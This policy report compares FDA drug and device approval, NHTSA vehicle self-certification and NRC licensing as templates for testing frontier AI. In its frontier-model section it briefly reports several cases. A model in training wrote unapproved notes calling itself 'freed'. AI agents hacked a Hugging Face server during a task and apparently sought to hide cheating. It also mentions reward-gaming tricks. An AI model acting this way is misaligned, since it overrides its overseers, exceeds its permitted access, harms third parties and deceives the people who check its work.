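# Premarket approval, self-certification and staged licensing as models for testing frontier AI

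## What the three agencies oversee, and what a frontier AI model is

Three United States agencies regulate dangerous products in different ways. Under premarket approval, a company must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Under self-certification, a carmaker declares that its own vehicles meet the federal safety standards without seeking approval first, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards. Under staged licensing, a company that wants a nuclear reactor needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at successive steps, chiefly to build the reactor and then to operate it. All three arrangements now come up in arguments about frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

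### Drugs, cars and reactors

The FDA also regulates food, medical devices, cosmetics and tobacco, but people who cite it as a model usually have drugs in mind. Its main drug statute is the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which Congress passed after a toxic medicine killed about a hundred people. Biological medicines such as antibodies need a licence under a second law, the Public Health Service Act. In 2025 the agency's drug centre approved 46 novel drugs, meaning drugs new to the American market, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). New dosage forms, formulations and the like brought the total to 123 products. The centre also sent 19 letters declining to approve novel drugs as submitted, and received over 3,000 applications to begin testing a drug in people. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists the year's 46th approval on 9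 October, a slightly faster pace than in 2025. The agency measures the size of the industry by factories rather than firms, and its *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* lists 5,953 sites worldwide in September 2025, of which 1,704 make medical gases such as oxygen.

NHTSA is part of the Department of Transportation and works under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. It writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set performance requirements for equipment such as brakes, lamps and seat belts. It does not approve cars, so it has no annual count of approvals to compare with the FDA's 46. The closest figure to a yearly caseload is its roughly one thousand recalls a year, including those for tyres and child seats. Americans buy around 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, nearly all from fewer than twenty large manufacturing groups, but the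 agency also oversees many small makers of trailers, buses and motorcycles.

The NRC, an independent commission, oversees far fewer objects. Its governing statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, opened nuclear energy to private companies after a period of government monopoly. NEI Magazine's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* counts 95 operating commercial reactors, including Palisades in Michigan, which has regained its operating status but not yet restarted. Fewer than thirty companies run them. The agency can track each reactor individually. One edition of its daily *Power Reactor Status Report* lists the Columbia plant in Washington State at 45 per cent power after a pump tripped. New reactors are rare. In five of the eight quarters from April 2024 to March 2026, the NRC completed no licensing action for new reactors in the category it tracks under a 2019 law on nuclear licensing.

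### Control before sale and control after it

Control before sale works through a gate, a point that a firm may not pass until it has met some legal condition. The condition may be an official's approval or as little as submitting a form. Control after sale works through postmarket backstops, which include inspections, recalls, incident-reporting duties and orders to withdraw a product. Lawsuits also provide some control, since a firm that expects to pay damages has a reason to take care. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argues in *Slippery slop* that product liability and negligence law already apply to AI companies.

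An official who must approve a product before it is sold can reject or delay a good one, and the people it would have helped may never hear of it. If control begins only after sale, a defect may not be discovered until it hurts somebody, which matters more when the harm cannot be repaired. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on money being able to make up for the harm afterwards, which it cannot do after a catastrophe. An opposing column, the Idaho State Journal's *The only thing we have to fear is government AI intervention itself*, argues that if a federal committee had decided which early cars could be sold, carmakers would have worked to satisfy regulators instead of drivers. The column credits the government with rules for the road and none for the car itself, but federal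 standards have governed car design since the late 1960s.

None of the three agencies relies on only one kind of control. After the FDA approves a drug, its maker must still report serious and unexpected adverse reactions within 15 days, according to the AI Now Institute's *Comparison of FDA Mechanisms and AI Regulatory Proposals* (2024). The NRC reviews the performance of operating reactors every quarter. NHTSA does most of its work after cars are sold, but it also publishes the standards a car must meet before it can be sold.

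### Four questions to ask of any regime

Words like "licence" and "approval" cover very different arrangements, so it helps to ask the same questions about each: who produces the evidence, who decides, what happens if the regulator doesn't respond, and what happens when the product changes.

Evidence costs money, and the party that has to produce it usually also carries the burden of proof, so it loses if the evidence is insufficient. Drug companies design and pay for their own trials, while the FDA reviews the plans and audits the trial sites. For cars, the burden falls largely on NHTSA, which has to show that a car is defective or breaks a standard to force a recall on an unwilling manufacturer.

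An official, the firm itself, or a private assessor authorised by the government may make the decision. The party that decides need not be the one that produces the evidence. A drug company produces nearly all the evidence on a new drug but has no say in the decision, while a carmaker both produces the evidence and makes the decision.

Each law sets a default for what a firm may do until the agency acts, which matters because agencies run short of staff, miss deadlines and put off hard cases. A finished drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, however long that takes. The default is reversed for human trials, which a company may generally begin 30 days after filing its application unless the FDA objects. A duty to notify the agency, with a deadline for objections, is therefore a much weaker check than a duty to obtain approval, even where the paperwork looks alike.

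A regulator examines a product as it is on a particular day. Rules on change control determine which later changes need new permission, which need only a report, and which the firm may make freely. Software seldom goes a month without changing, whereas a drug tablet can keep the same composition for decades.

### How a frontier model comes about

The core of a frontier model is a very large file of numbers called weights. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them as parameters that scale the signals between a network's artificial neurons and so determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer builds ordinary software around the weights: an interface, filters that block some requests, and often tools that let the model search the web or run code. Development happens in stages that overlap and repeat.

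The longest and most expensive stage is usually pretraining. The developer gathers trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) of text and code, often with images as well, and has the network predict each token from those before it. If the network gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its error on that token is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is small. An algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average error. For a network that uses all its weights on every token, the run takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. A network with a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Legislators often use this quantity, called training compute, to define which models a rule covers, because a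 developer can estimate it before the run begins.

The finished network's abilities are harder to estimate. Average error falls fairly predictably as compute grows, but particular abilities, including dangerous ones, can come as a surprise. The weights can also be stolen as soon as they exist. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to protect its weights better and to improve alignment, the fit between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions.

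After pretraining, a network can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse harmful requests. Post-training turns it into a usable assistant or agent. Developers first train it on examples of good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. A careless scoring rule rewards the wrong behaviour, such as a trick that passes the test without doing the job. Problems can also appear during training. While OpenAI was training one unreleased model, the model sometimes added unapproved instructions to its notes on its own work, once writing that it was "freed" and answered to no one, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. OpenAI called the behaviour extremely rare.

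Evaluation continues throughout and is most intensive before release. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, including dangerous things. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants compulsory tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research and development, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Other evaluations test whether a model's safeguards hold when someone tries to get around them. Companies do most of the testing themselves, but outsiders also take part. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, has agreements with five developers to examine models before release.

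A capability evaluation can show that a model is able to do something, such as break into a test network, but it can't show that the model is unable to, because it might have succeeded with other testers, better tools or more time. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, go further and say that nobody yet knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. A model can also do damage while working for its own developer. Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’* reports that in 2026 a group of AI agents working on a task for OpenAI hacked into a server of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also appeared to look for ways to hide that they had cheated on the task.

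A developer's own staff may be using a model long before the public sees it. Drugs and cars have no close equivalent to this internal deployment, because the main internal use of a frontier model is to write code and run experiments for the next one. A model used this way may have access to the company's systems and to the training of its successor. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with no human involved. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait after training before it lets a model that advances the frontier work on the next generation's capabilities. It is less clear whether an outside body could impose such checks on a company. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, finds it practical in principle to require an evaluation before a model helps build its successor, but asks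 who would set the criteria and who would decide whether the model had met them.

Developers release models in two main ways. Most leading American developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access, so they can watch for misuse, add filters and cut users off. The government can also make them cut users off. According to CSIS, a federal export-control directive on 12 June 2026 blocked non-U.S. citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Developers can instead publish the weights for anyone to copy, run and alter. With open weights, outside researchers can study the model freely and users need not depend on the developer. But users can also train the safeguards away, and no one can recall the copies.

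A frontier model also changes after release. Fable was at version 5 in June 2026; by November Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Between numbered versions, a developer can revise the model's standing instructions, loosen a filter or connect a new tool. Any of these changes may alter what users can do with the model, even if its weights stay the same.

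### The argument over which model to copy

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, said in the autumn of 2026 that developers should have to convince a regulator before release, as drug companies must. He said this "seems like the very least we should have for AI". Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, had ruled out formal licensing in July, as the headline of PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) suggests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, favours a "lighter touch" and thinks the world should accept some bad outcomes to get AI's benefits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026).

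Others would spread the checks across a model's development or give them to a new kind of body. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for outside testing and for risk assessments at the start of training, at the start of internal use and at release. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes an industry-funded standards body that would test models up to 30 days before release. Testing would be voluntary at first and later a condition of entering the American market. Congress may soon take up the matter. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats gain control of both chambers in January 2027. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any law they pass will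 have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation.

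## Premarket approval of drugs by the FDA

The FDA controls new drugs through what Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call approval regulation. They define it as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step.

Many rules that resemble approval lack its testing or its veto. Registration puts a firm or product on an official list without judging the product. Premarket notification lets the firm go ahead unless the regulator objects in time. Disclosure rules make a firm hand over information, perhaps including test results, but sale doesn't depend on what the information shows. Carpenter and Ezell's example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, which required developers of certain powerful models to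 report test results to the government. Conformity assessment is closer to approval because someone checks the product against standards before sale, as the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. But the checker is often the maker or a private body, and decides only whether the product meets the standard. No published standard specifies what a new heart drug must contain, so the FDA has to judge each one on its own evidence.

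Carpenter (2024) points out in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a government can also restrict entry to a market by requiring only a fee or a form. He adds that the FDA does not generally approve foods before sale, although it inspects the firms that make them.

### A new drug's route to market

Before giving a new drug to people, a company tests it for toxicity in the laboratory and in animals. Frances Kelsey, who joined the FDA as a reviewer in 1960, explained in an agency oral history that the longer animal studies always include a dose high enough to do harm. A drug that damages the liver at a very high dose may still be usable if it works at a low one, but doctors then know to watch the liver. Since 2022, the law has also allowed companies to use cell-based tests and computer models in place of some animal studies.

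The company then files an investigational new drug application with the animal results, the manufacturing details and a plan for the first human trial. During the 30-day wait, the FDA can impose a clinical hold if it sees an unreasonable risk to the volunteers. A hold blocks the trial until the company has dealt with the problem. If the FDA raises no objection, the trial needs only an ethics committee's agreement.

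This check dates only from the 1960s. The 1938 Act directed the agency to exempt drugs that qualified experts were investigating, and did not require companies to submit animal results before testing drugs on people. U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) allowed the FDA to demand those results in advance, along with records of what happened in the trials. The amendments also required investigators to obtain patients' consent, with some exceptions.

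Human trials normally run in three phases, and the FDA's regulations give typical sizes for each. Phase 1 involves roughly 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, and shows how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests the drug in patients with the disease, usually no more than several hundred, to find out whether it seems to work and at what dose. Phase 3 enrols several hundred to several thousand patients and supplies most of the evidence for the FDA's final decision. Trials for rare diseases can be much smaller.

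Patients often get better or worse for reasons unrelated to the drug, so a phase 3 trial needs a comparison. In the most common design, researchers randomly assign some patients to the drug and the rest to a placebo or an existing treatment, and neither patients nor doctors know who received which. A drug can still pass every phase with a rare but serious side effect undiscovered, because a trial may include too few people to reveal it. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, the probability of seeing it at least once among 3,000 people taking the drug is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent.

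A company risks spending years on a trial that the FDA later finds inadequate. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, it can ask the agency for a meeting beforehand to agree on the trial's design and size. Once testing begins, neither side can change a written agreement alone, unless the head of the reviewing division decides in writing that a substantial scientific issue has emerged. This protects the company if the FDA changes its mind, and makes it harder for the company to redefine success after seeing the results.

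If the trials go well, the company files a new drug application. It must contain full reports of the studies on safety and effectiveness, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed labelling. According to *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications* in the eCFR, the online text of the federal regulations, the FDA may reject an application if it omits the report of any study the company sponsored, including a trial that went badly, and doesn't explain why. Kelsey recalled that the application for thalidomide, the sedative she kept off the American market, ran to four volumes, while later applications ran to 150 or 200 volumes, each as thick as a big-city phone book.

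The FDA checks the company's conclusions itself. Companies submit data on individual patients, so agency statisticians can rerun the analyses with different assumptions, for example about patients who dropped out. Physicians, pharmacologists and chemists review the parts of the application in their fields, and inspectors visit trial sites and factories. A serious problem in any one of these areas can be enough for the FDA to refuse approval, so an effective drug may be refused because of problems at the factory that makes it.

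When a drug raises hard questions, the FDA may convene an advisory committee of outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public and usually vote. The vote does not bind the agency. Not every drug goes to a committee, but the FDA must explain why if it doesn't refer one with a new active ingredient.

Towards the end of the review, the FDA and the company settle the drug's labelling, which tells doctors what the drug is for, how much to give and what to watch for. The law requires a drug to be safe and effective under the conditions in its labelling, so the FDA approves it only for particular uses. Doctors may still prescribe it for other purposes.

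The FDA ends its review by issuing either an approval letter or a complete response letter, which lists the deficiencies that prevent approval. A company that receives a complete response letter can fix the problems and resubmit, withdraw the application, or ask for a hearing. If it does nothing for a year, the FDA may treat the application as withdrawn. For decades outsiders seldom saw these letters, but in 2025 the agency began to publish them.

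The FDA reports that it approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, of which 34 were new molecular entities (broadly, conventional chemical drugs with a new active ingredient) and 12 were biologics. It approved 32 of them before any other country did. In 2024 it approved 50 novel drugs (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*). Counts of approvals and refusals are a poor measure of how many drugs the approval requirement keeps off the market, because roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, and most of those fail or lose their backing before the company files for approval.

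### Review clocks and fast routes

The statute gives the FDA 180 days from filing to approve an application or offer a hearing, or longer if the company agrees. In practice, the FDA works to performance goals, which it accepts in return for the fees that drug companies have paid towards the cost of review since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. For drugs with a new active ingredient, it aims to act on 90 per cent of applications within ten months of the filing date under standard review, and within six months under priority review. The filing date falls 60 days after the application arrives, so the targets are about twelve and eight months from arrival.

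The FDA can meet its review-time target by either approving a drug or issuing a complete response letter, which declines to approve the application in its current form. If the FDA misses the target, the company still can't sell the drug. Companies therefore have reason to want a well-staffed agency, and the fee for an application with clinical data exceeded $4 million in the 2026 fiscal year. According to AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the fees give the agency adequate resources for its reviews but also give the industry leverage, because the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay them.

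Priority review is meant for drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition, but a company can also get it with a voucher. Congress lets the FDA award vouchers to companies that gain approval for drugs against certain neglected diseases. The holder can use the voucher to speed up the review of a different drug or sell the voucher to another company, often for around $100 million.

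In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which aims to cut the review to one or two months. Companies qualify by serving national priorities, such as making drugs in the United States or lowering prices. They must submit their manufacturing information and draft labelling at least 60 days before the rest of the application. A team from several offices then reviews the application together, and can take longer if it is incomplete or unusually complex. The agency named the first nine recipients in October 2025.

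Vouchers shorten the review but not the trials, which usually take several years. Saving most of a year is worth a great deal to a company with a successful drug. But the review is the only stage at which people outside the company go through the whole file, and reviewers who have only a month may miss problems.

Other approval routes shorten the testing. Accelerated approval lets a company rely on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and usually requires it to confirm the benefit in later trials. In November 2025 FDA leaders proposed a "plausible mechanism" route for treatments tailored to so few patients that a conventional trial is impossible.

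### What happens if the regulator says nothing

The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act required a company to show that its drug was safe, and the government could refuse an application for lack of evidence. But an application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the government acted first. Officials could postpone that date to no later than 180 days after filing, and they had to offer the company a hearing before refusing. The FDA's own history, *1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, describes the law as requiring premarket approval, which is accurate about the burden of proof but misleading about what happened if the government did not act.

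Kelsey worked under this rule. If the reviewers had no objection, or forgot, the drug "automatically became approved and the company could put it on the market", she told the FDA's interviewers. On day 59 of every application, somebody prodded the reviewers to make sure they had sent a letter if they had any concerns. She understood that the agency had once missed the deadline. When she arrived, it had about a dozen medical officers reviewing new drugs, some of them half-time, because the pay was low and few physicians wanted a desk job. The shortage of reviewers made it easier for companies to get drugs through.

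Under the 1938 rule, if a sedative's maker had not done any long-term toxicity studies, a reviewer who noticed the gap could write before day 60 that the application was incomplete. The company then had to supply more information and resubmit, which started a new 60-day period. Reviewers delayed thalidomide this way. If the FDA sent no letter, the application took effect and the company could sell the drug.

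If the government missed the 60-day deadline, the burden of proof shifted to it from the company. Until then, it could refuse the drug because nobody had shown it to be safe. Afterward, it could suspend the application only by proving that the drug was unsafe, using clinical experience or newly available tests, or that the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact. The missing studies were not in themselves a ground for suspension.

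The 1962 amendments reversed the default by barring companies from selling a new drug unless an FDA approval is in effect, which requires a decision by the agency. If the sedative's file is incomplete on day 60 and nobody at the FDA has opened it, the drug stays off the market. It stays off on day 180 as well, even though the agency has then missed its statutory deadline. The company might go to court to force a decision, but the delay doesn't entitle it to sell. Congress let earlier drugs keep their legal status. Under the transition rule in the FDA's copy of the amendments, an application that was already "effective" became an "approved" one.

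The FDA now has 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review. If it refuses to file a company's application for a sedative because the toxicity studies are missing, the company can ask within 30 days for an informal conference and afterwards insist that the agency file the application over protest. The FDA must then review the application as it stands, but may well reject it, and the company cannot sell the drug in the meantime.

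A slow or understaffed regulator does harm under either default. The 1962 rule shifted that harm from patients who might take an unsafe drug, as under the 1938 rule, to the company and to patients waiting for a good drug. The change also gave companies much more reason to help pay for the FDA's reviewers, because an overworked agency no longer meant automatic clearance.

### Medical devices as a hard case

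The FDA's rules for medical devices show more clearly than its rules for drugs how much premarket checks can vary within one agency. Since the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, the FDA has sorted devices into three classes by risk. Class III contains the riskiest and most novel devices, such as heart valves, and most of these need full premarket approval. According to Carpenter, the manufacturer must submit laboratory and animal tests on matters such as toxicity, wear and shelf life, and clinical investigations that report complications, device failures and patient complaints. The FDA then decides whether there is reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

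Most devices that need a review take another route, named after section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer must show "substantial equivalence" to a device already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use and the same technological characteristics as the predicate. If the characteristics differ, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Bench tests are often enough, and most submissions contain no human trial. The FDA "clears" these devices rather than "approving" them, though advertisements often call them "approved".

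Premarket approval can involve far more scrutiny than 510(k) clearance. In *Medtronic v. Lohr*, a 1996 case about a pacemaker lead, the Supreme Court noted that a premarket approval review took about 1,200 hours and a 510(k) review about 20. The figures are old, but they reflect a difference in standards, since the FDA must decide whether a device is safe and effective to grant premarket approval but only whether it is enough like another device to grant 510(k) clearance.

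A finding of equivalence is only as good as the predicate, the already marketed device used for comparison. Suppose the FDA clears device B as equivalent to device A, which was on sale before 1976 and never had a full review. It later clears C as equivalent to B, and D as equivalent to C. Each step may be small and honestly argued, yet D can end up far from A, and nobody has examined the whole chain. A new device with no predicate can't use this route. The law automatically puts it in Class III, though the manufacturer of a lower-risk device can ask the FDA to reclassify it through the De Novo procedure.

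The law still calls a 510(k) submission a premarket notification, which was accurate in 1976, when a manufacturer had to give 90 days' notice before marketing a device. Since 1990, however, the statute has defined substantial equivalence as a finding the FDA makes by order, so a manufacturer that hears nothing must keep waiting, just as a drug company must. This gives the FDA the veto in Carpenter and Ezell's definition. The testing is weaker than for drugs, because the manufacturer need only produce enough evidence to support the claim of equivalence, which is a fairly easy standard to meet. The great majority of the more than one thousand AI-enabled devices on the FDA's public list came to market by this route.

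### How approval changes what firms do

Approval regulation has most of its effect before the regulator makes a decision. Carpenter and Ezell argue that regulators usually set a higher standard for launching a product than firms would set for themselves, so firms test more than they otherwise would and follow the regulator's preferred methods more closely. Their argument draws on formal models by Carpenter and others.

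Suppose a company thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that its drug is good. Selling a good drug would make it $900 million, and selling a bad one would lose it $100 million in lawsuits and withdrawn stock. One more trial would cost $100 million and show for certain whether the drug is good. Without a regulator, the expected profit from selling at once is 0.25 × 900 − 0.75 × 100, or $150 million. Running the trial and selling only if the drug is good has an expected profit of 0.25 × 900 − 100, or $125 million. The company therefore expects to make more by skipping the trial, even though the drug is probably bad.

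If a regulator won't approve a drug with a one-in-four chance of being good, the company can no longer sell it at once. The trial still has an expected profit of $125 million, so the company runs it and produces more evidence about the drug. But if the company had put the drug's chance of being good at 10 per cent, the trial would have had an expected loss of $10 million, and the rule would have led the company to drop a drug that might have turned out to be good.

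Carpenter does not settle whether the extra testing is worthwhile. The answer depends partly on how useful the results are to people other than the firm that paid for them, such as doctors and other researchers. The AI Now Institute considers the results very valuable. It cites Amy Kapczynski, a member of the project's advisory council, who argues that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

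Drug companies also have reason to behave well because they depend on the FDA's future decisions. Even a profitable company needs new approvals, since new products earn more than old ones, partly because patents expire. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a good reputation with the agency can raise the chance of approval and shorten the expected wait. A company that hides a bad result risks trouble with its next drug as well as the current one. This pressure should be strongest before a drug goes on sale, when the company most needs the agency's approval, and the AI Now Institute likewise finds that the FDA's power drops significantly once a product is on the market.

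Both incentives have limits. In the models, the regulator generally sees every experiment, but Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a company may have access to parts of its phase 3 records that the regulator lacks. Kelsey faced a cruder version of this problem with thalidomide. Its American sponsor gave her a list of the thirty or forty doctors whose findings it had submitted, and she learned only after the drug's withdrawal that about a thousand more doctors had received it. Reputation also matters less to a firm with no next product. A start-up with one drug and a year's money left has strong reason to get that drug approved but little reason to care what the FDA thinks of the company afterwards.

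## Self-certification by vehicle manufacturers

Once a carmaker has determined that a new car meets the federal safety standards, it attaches a label certifying this and starts selling. Nobody may sell a new car without the certification, but the manufacturer issues it without government approval.

### From the drawing board to the dealer

There are several dozen Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and each applies only to certain kinds of vehicle or equipment. The manufacturer first works out which ones cover its new model. For an ordinary car, these include standards on brakes, lamps, mirrors, wipers, seat belts, fuel leaks and crash protection.

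The manufacturer then chooses what evidence to gather. Each standard sets out the test that NHTSA will use, but the manufacturer does not have to run that test. It may rely on computer simulations, a supplier's data or results from a similar car, so long as the new car would pass if NHTSA tested it. Large manufacturers usually crash many prototypes anyway, and aim to beat the limits by a margin because cars off the same production line vary slightly. Manufacturers don't have to send NHTSA the results unless it asks. They must send it a key to their vehicle identification numbers at least 60 days before the first sale, but this is for record-keeping, and they don't have to wait for a reply.

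Section 30115 of title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the manufacturer to certify to the dealer, on delivery, that the car complies with all applicable federal safety standards in effect on its date of manufacture. The manufacturer does this with a label permanently fixed to the car, normally beside the driver's door. The label certifies that individual car, but only against the existing standards, so a certified car can still be dangerous in a way that no standard addresses.

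Some vehicles have more than one manufacturer. For example, one company may build the cab and chassis of an ambulance and another may add the body. The second company must certify, for each standard, either that it has followed the first company's compliance documents or that it takes responsibility for compliance itself.

A company may not issue a certificate if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. This rule covers carelessness as well as dishonesty, because a company that never checked its car can hardly claim it had no reason to know. The statute doesn't list the checks that count as reasonable, which depend largely on the company's resources and what it knew. For example, a manufacturer whose prototype barely passed a crash test might switch to a cheaper airbag without testing or analysing the change. If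 the production cars then fail, the earlier pass will be a weak defence.

Selling a car that does not comply is illegal even if the label certifies that it does. Civil penalties can exceed $27,000 per car, up to a maximum of nearly $140 million for a related series of violations. Under the U.S. Code, a company can avoid these penalties if it had no reason to know of the problem despite reasonable care, but the company must prove this. Even a blameless manufacturer must normally notify the owners and repair the cars free of charge. If a dealer has not yet sold the cars, the manufacturer must either supply the parts to fix them or buy them back for the price the dealer paid, plus transport costs and at least one per cent a month.

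### A crash test in numbers

Standard No. 208 covers the protection of people inside a car during a crash. In one test, engineers belt two dummies into the front seats and run the car head-on into a fixed, rigid barrier. NHTSA may choose any speed up to 56 kilometres (35 miles) an hour, so the manufacturer has to be confident that the car would pass at every speed in that range. In another test, the dummies wear no belts, the speed is between 32 and 40 kilometres an hour, and the barrier may stand at an angle. The dummies represent a man of average build and a small woman, and sensors inside them record the forces.

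The car passes if the dummies stay inside it and every reading is within its limit:

| Measurement | Average man | Small woman |
|---|---|---|
| Head injury criterion | 700 | 700 |
| Chest acceleration, ignoring peaks totalling up to 3 milliseconds | 60 g | 60 g |
| Compression of the chest | 63 mm | 52 mm |
| Force along each thigh bone | 10.0 kN | 6.8 kN |
| Stretching force on the neck | 4.17 kN | 2.62 kN |
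| Compressing force on the neck | 4.0 kN | 2.52 kN |
| Neck injury index, combining force and bending | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The head injury criterion accounts for how violently the head decelerates and for how long. For any interval from *t*₁ to *t*₂ of up to 15 milliseconds, engineers calculate (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × *A*^2.5, where *A* is the head's average acceleration over the interval in multiples of gravity. The score is the highest value for any such interval in the crash. If the head decelerates at a steady 70 g for 15 milliseconds, the score is 0.015 × 70^2.5, or about 615, and the car passes. At 80 g the score is about 859, and the car fails.

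Anyone with a barrier, the right dummies and enough money can run this test and compare the readings with the limits, so the manufacturer can find out before the sale what NHTSA would find afterwards. Self-certification depends heavily on this. If the standard only required a car to be reasonably safe in a crash, the manufacturer's declaration would be little more than an opinion about its own product.

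### How NHTSA checks

NHTSA said in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of September 2016 that it obtains cars for compliance testing from ordinary dealerships, through competitive bidding. It does not ask manufacturers for samples, because they could specially prepare the cars they send. Contract laboratories then run the tests.

NHTSA cannot test every model against every standard each year. If 300 models each had to meet 40 standards, a full programme would take 12,000 tests. The agency probably runs hundreds a year, including tests of items such as child seats and tyres. It chooses which standards to test by how much harm a failure would do and by the pattern of complaints, recalls and earlier test failures. It gives priority to vehicles that sell in large numbers, are new or redesigned, or have failed before.

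When a car fails, NHTSA sends the manufacturer the result and asks for the evidence behind the certificate. The manufacturer may reply that the laboratory made a mistake, such as seating a dummy wrongly. If the manufacturer accepts that the car does not comply, it has five working days to report this to NHTSA, and must recall the cars unless it persuades the agency that the failure is inconsequential for safety. If it disputes the finding, NHTSA can order a recall after hearing the manufacturer's side, and the manufacturer can challenge the order in court.

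NHTSA can lose a recall case when its standard is unclear. In 1998 a federal appeals court blocked a recall of about 91,000 Chrysler cars whose seat-belt anchorages had failed the agency's test. The standard did not make clear where to place one piece of the test equipment, and the anchorages passed with it in a different position. The court held that Chrysler had no fair notice of the requirement, so NHTSA could not force a recall. A drug company that finds the FDA's expectations unclear has no such protection, since its drug stays off the market until the FDA is satisfied.

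NHTSA said in 2016 that self-certification had worked well and that violations with serious safety consequences were rare. The agency targets its tests at the most likely and most harmful failures, so a low failure rate is somewhat reassuring. But compliance tests can reveal only violations of existing standards. NHTSA has to rely on defect investigations to find other dangers, and these usually begin after something has gone wrong on the road.

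### Promises, outside certifiers and type approval

A carmaker that self-certifies its seat belts has to meet a standard that the government wrote, and faces penalties if it fails. Self-certification is sometimes confused with a voluntary promise, which has no such legal force. In 2016, for example, twenty carmakers promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all their new cars by September 2022. They set the target themselves, and a company that missed it would have broken no law.

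Third-party certification requires someone other than the maker to test or vouch for the product. American toymakers, for instance, need tests from an independent laboratory before they can certify a children's toy. NHTSA also uses independent laboratories, but it hires them itself to test cars already on sale, so a carmaker can begin selling without a laboratory's approval.

Europe uses type approval. The manufacturer applies to an authority in one EU member state, and a designated testing organisation tests representative vehicles or watches the manufacturer test them. If the results meet the standards, the authority approves the type, and the manufacturer may sell matching cars throughout the EU. The manufacturer then issues each car a certificate stating only that it matches the approved type. The main weakness is that later cars may be worse than the approved sample, so European authorities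 also check production and test some vehicles already on the market.

American cars also need one government approval before they can be sold. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must issue a certificate of conformity covering a new car's emissions. The manufacturer usually tests pre-production cars and submits the results, and the EPA can repeat the tests in its own laboratory. Each certificate covers a group of similar cars for one model year. Official approval does not rule out cheating, since Volkswagen obtained certificates for years using software that detected the test and reduced emissions while it ran.

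Electric cars need the certificate too. In 2010 Tesla agreed to pay $275,000 for selling Roadsters without one for most of the previous year. Yet Tesla could certify the airbags in the same cars itself. An industry can therefore fall under more than one regime, and a legislator could likewise require prior approval for one danger of an AI model and self-certification for another.

### Automated driving and the missing standard

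The federal standards are designed for vehicles driven by people. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, pointed this out in its comments on an application by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Many standards require equipment that only a human driver would use, and none measures how well a car drives itself. A 2016 study by the Department of Transportation's Volpe research centre, reported in METRO Magazine, also found that the standards did not directly address automated driving.

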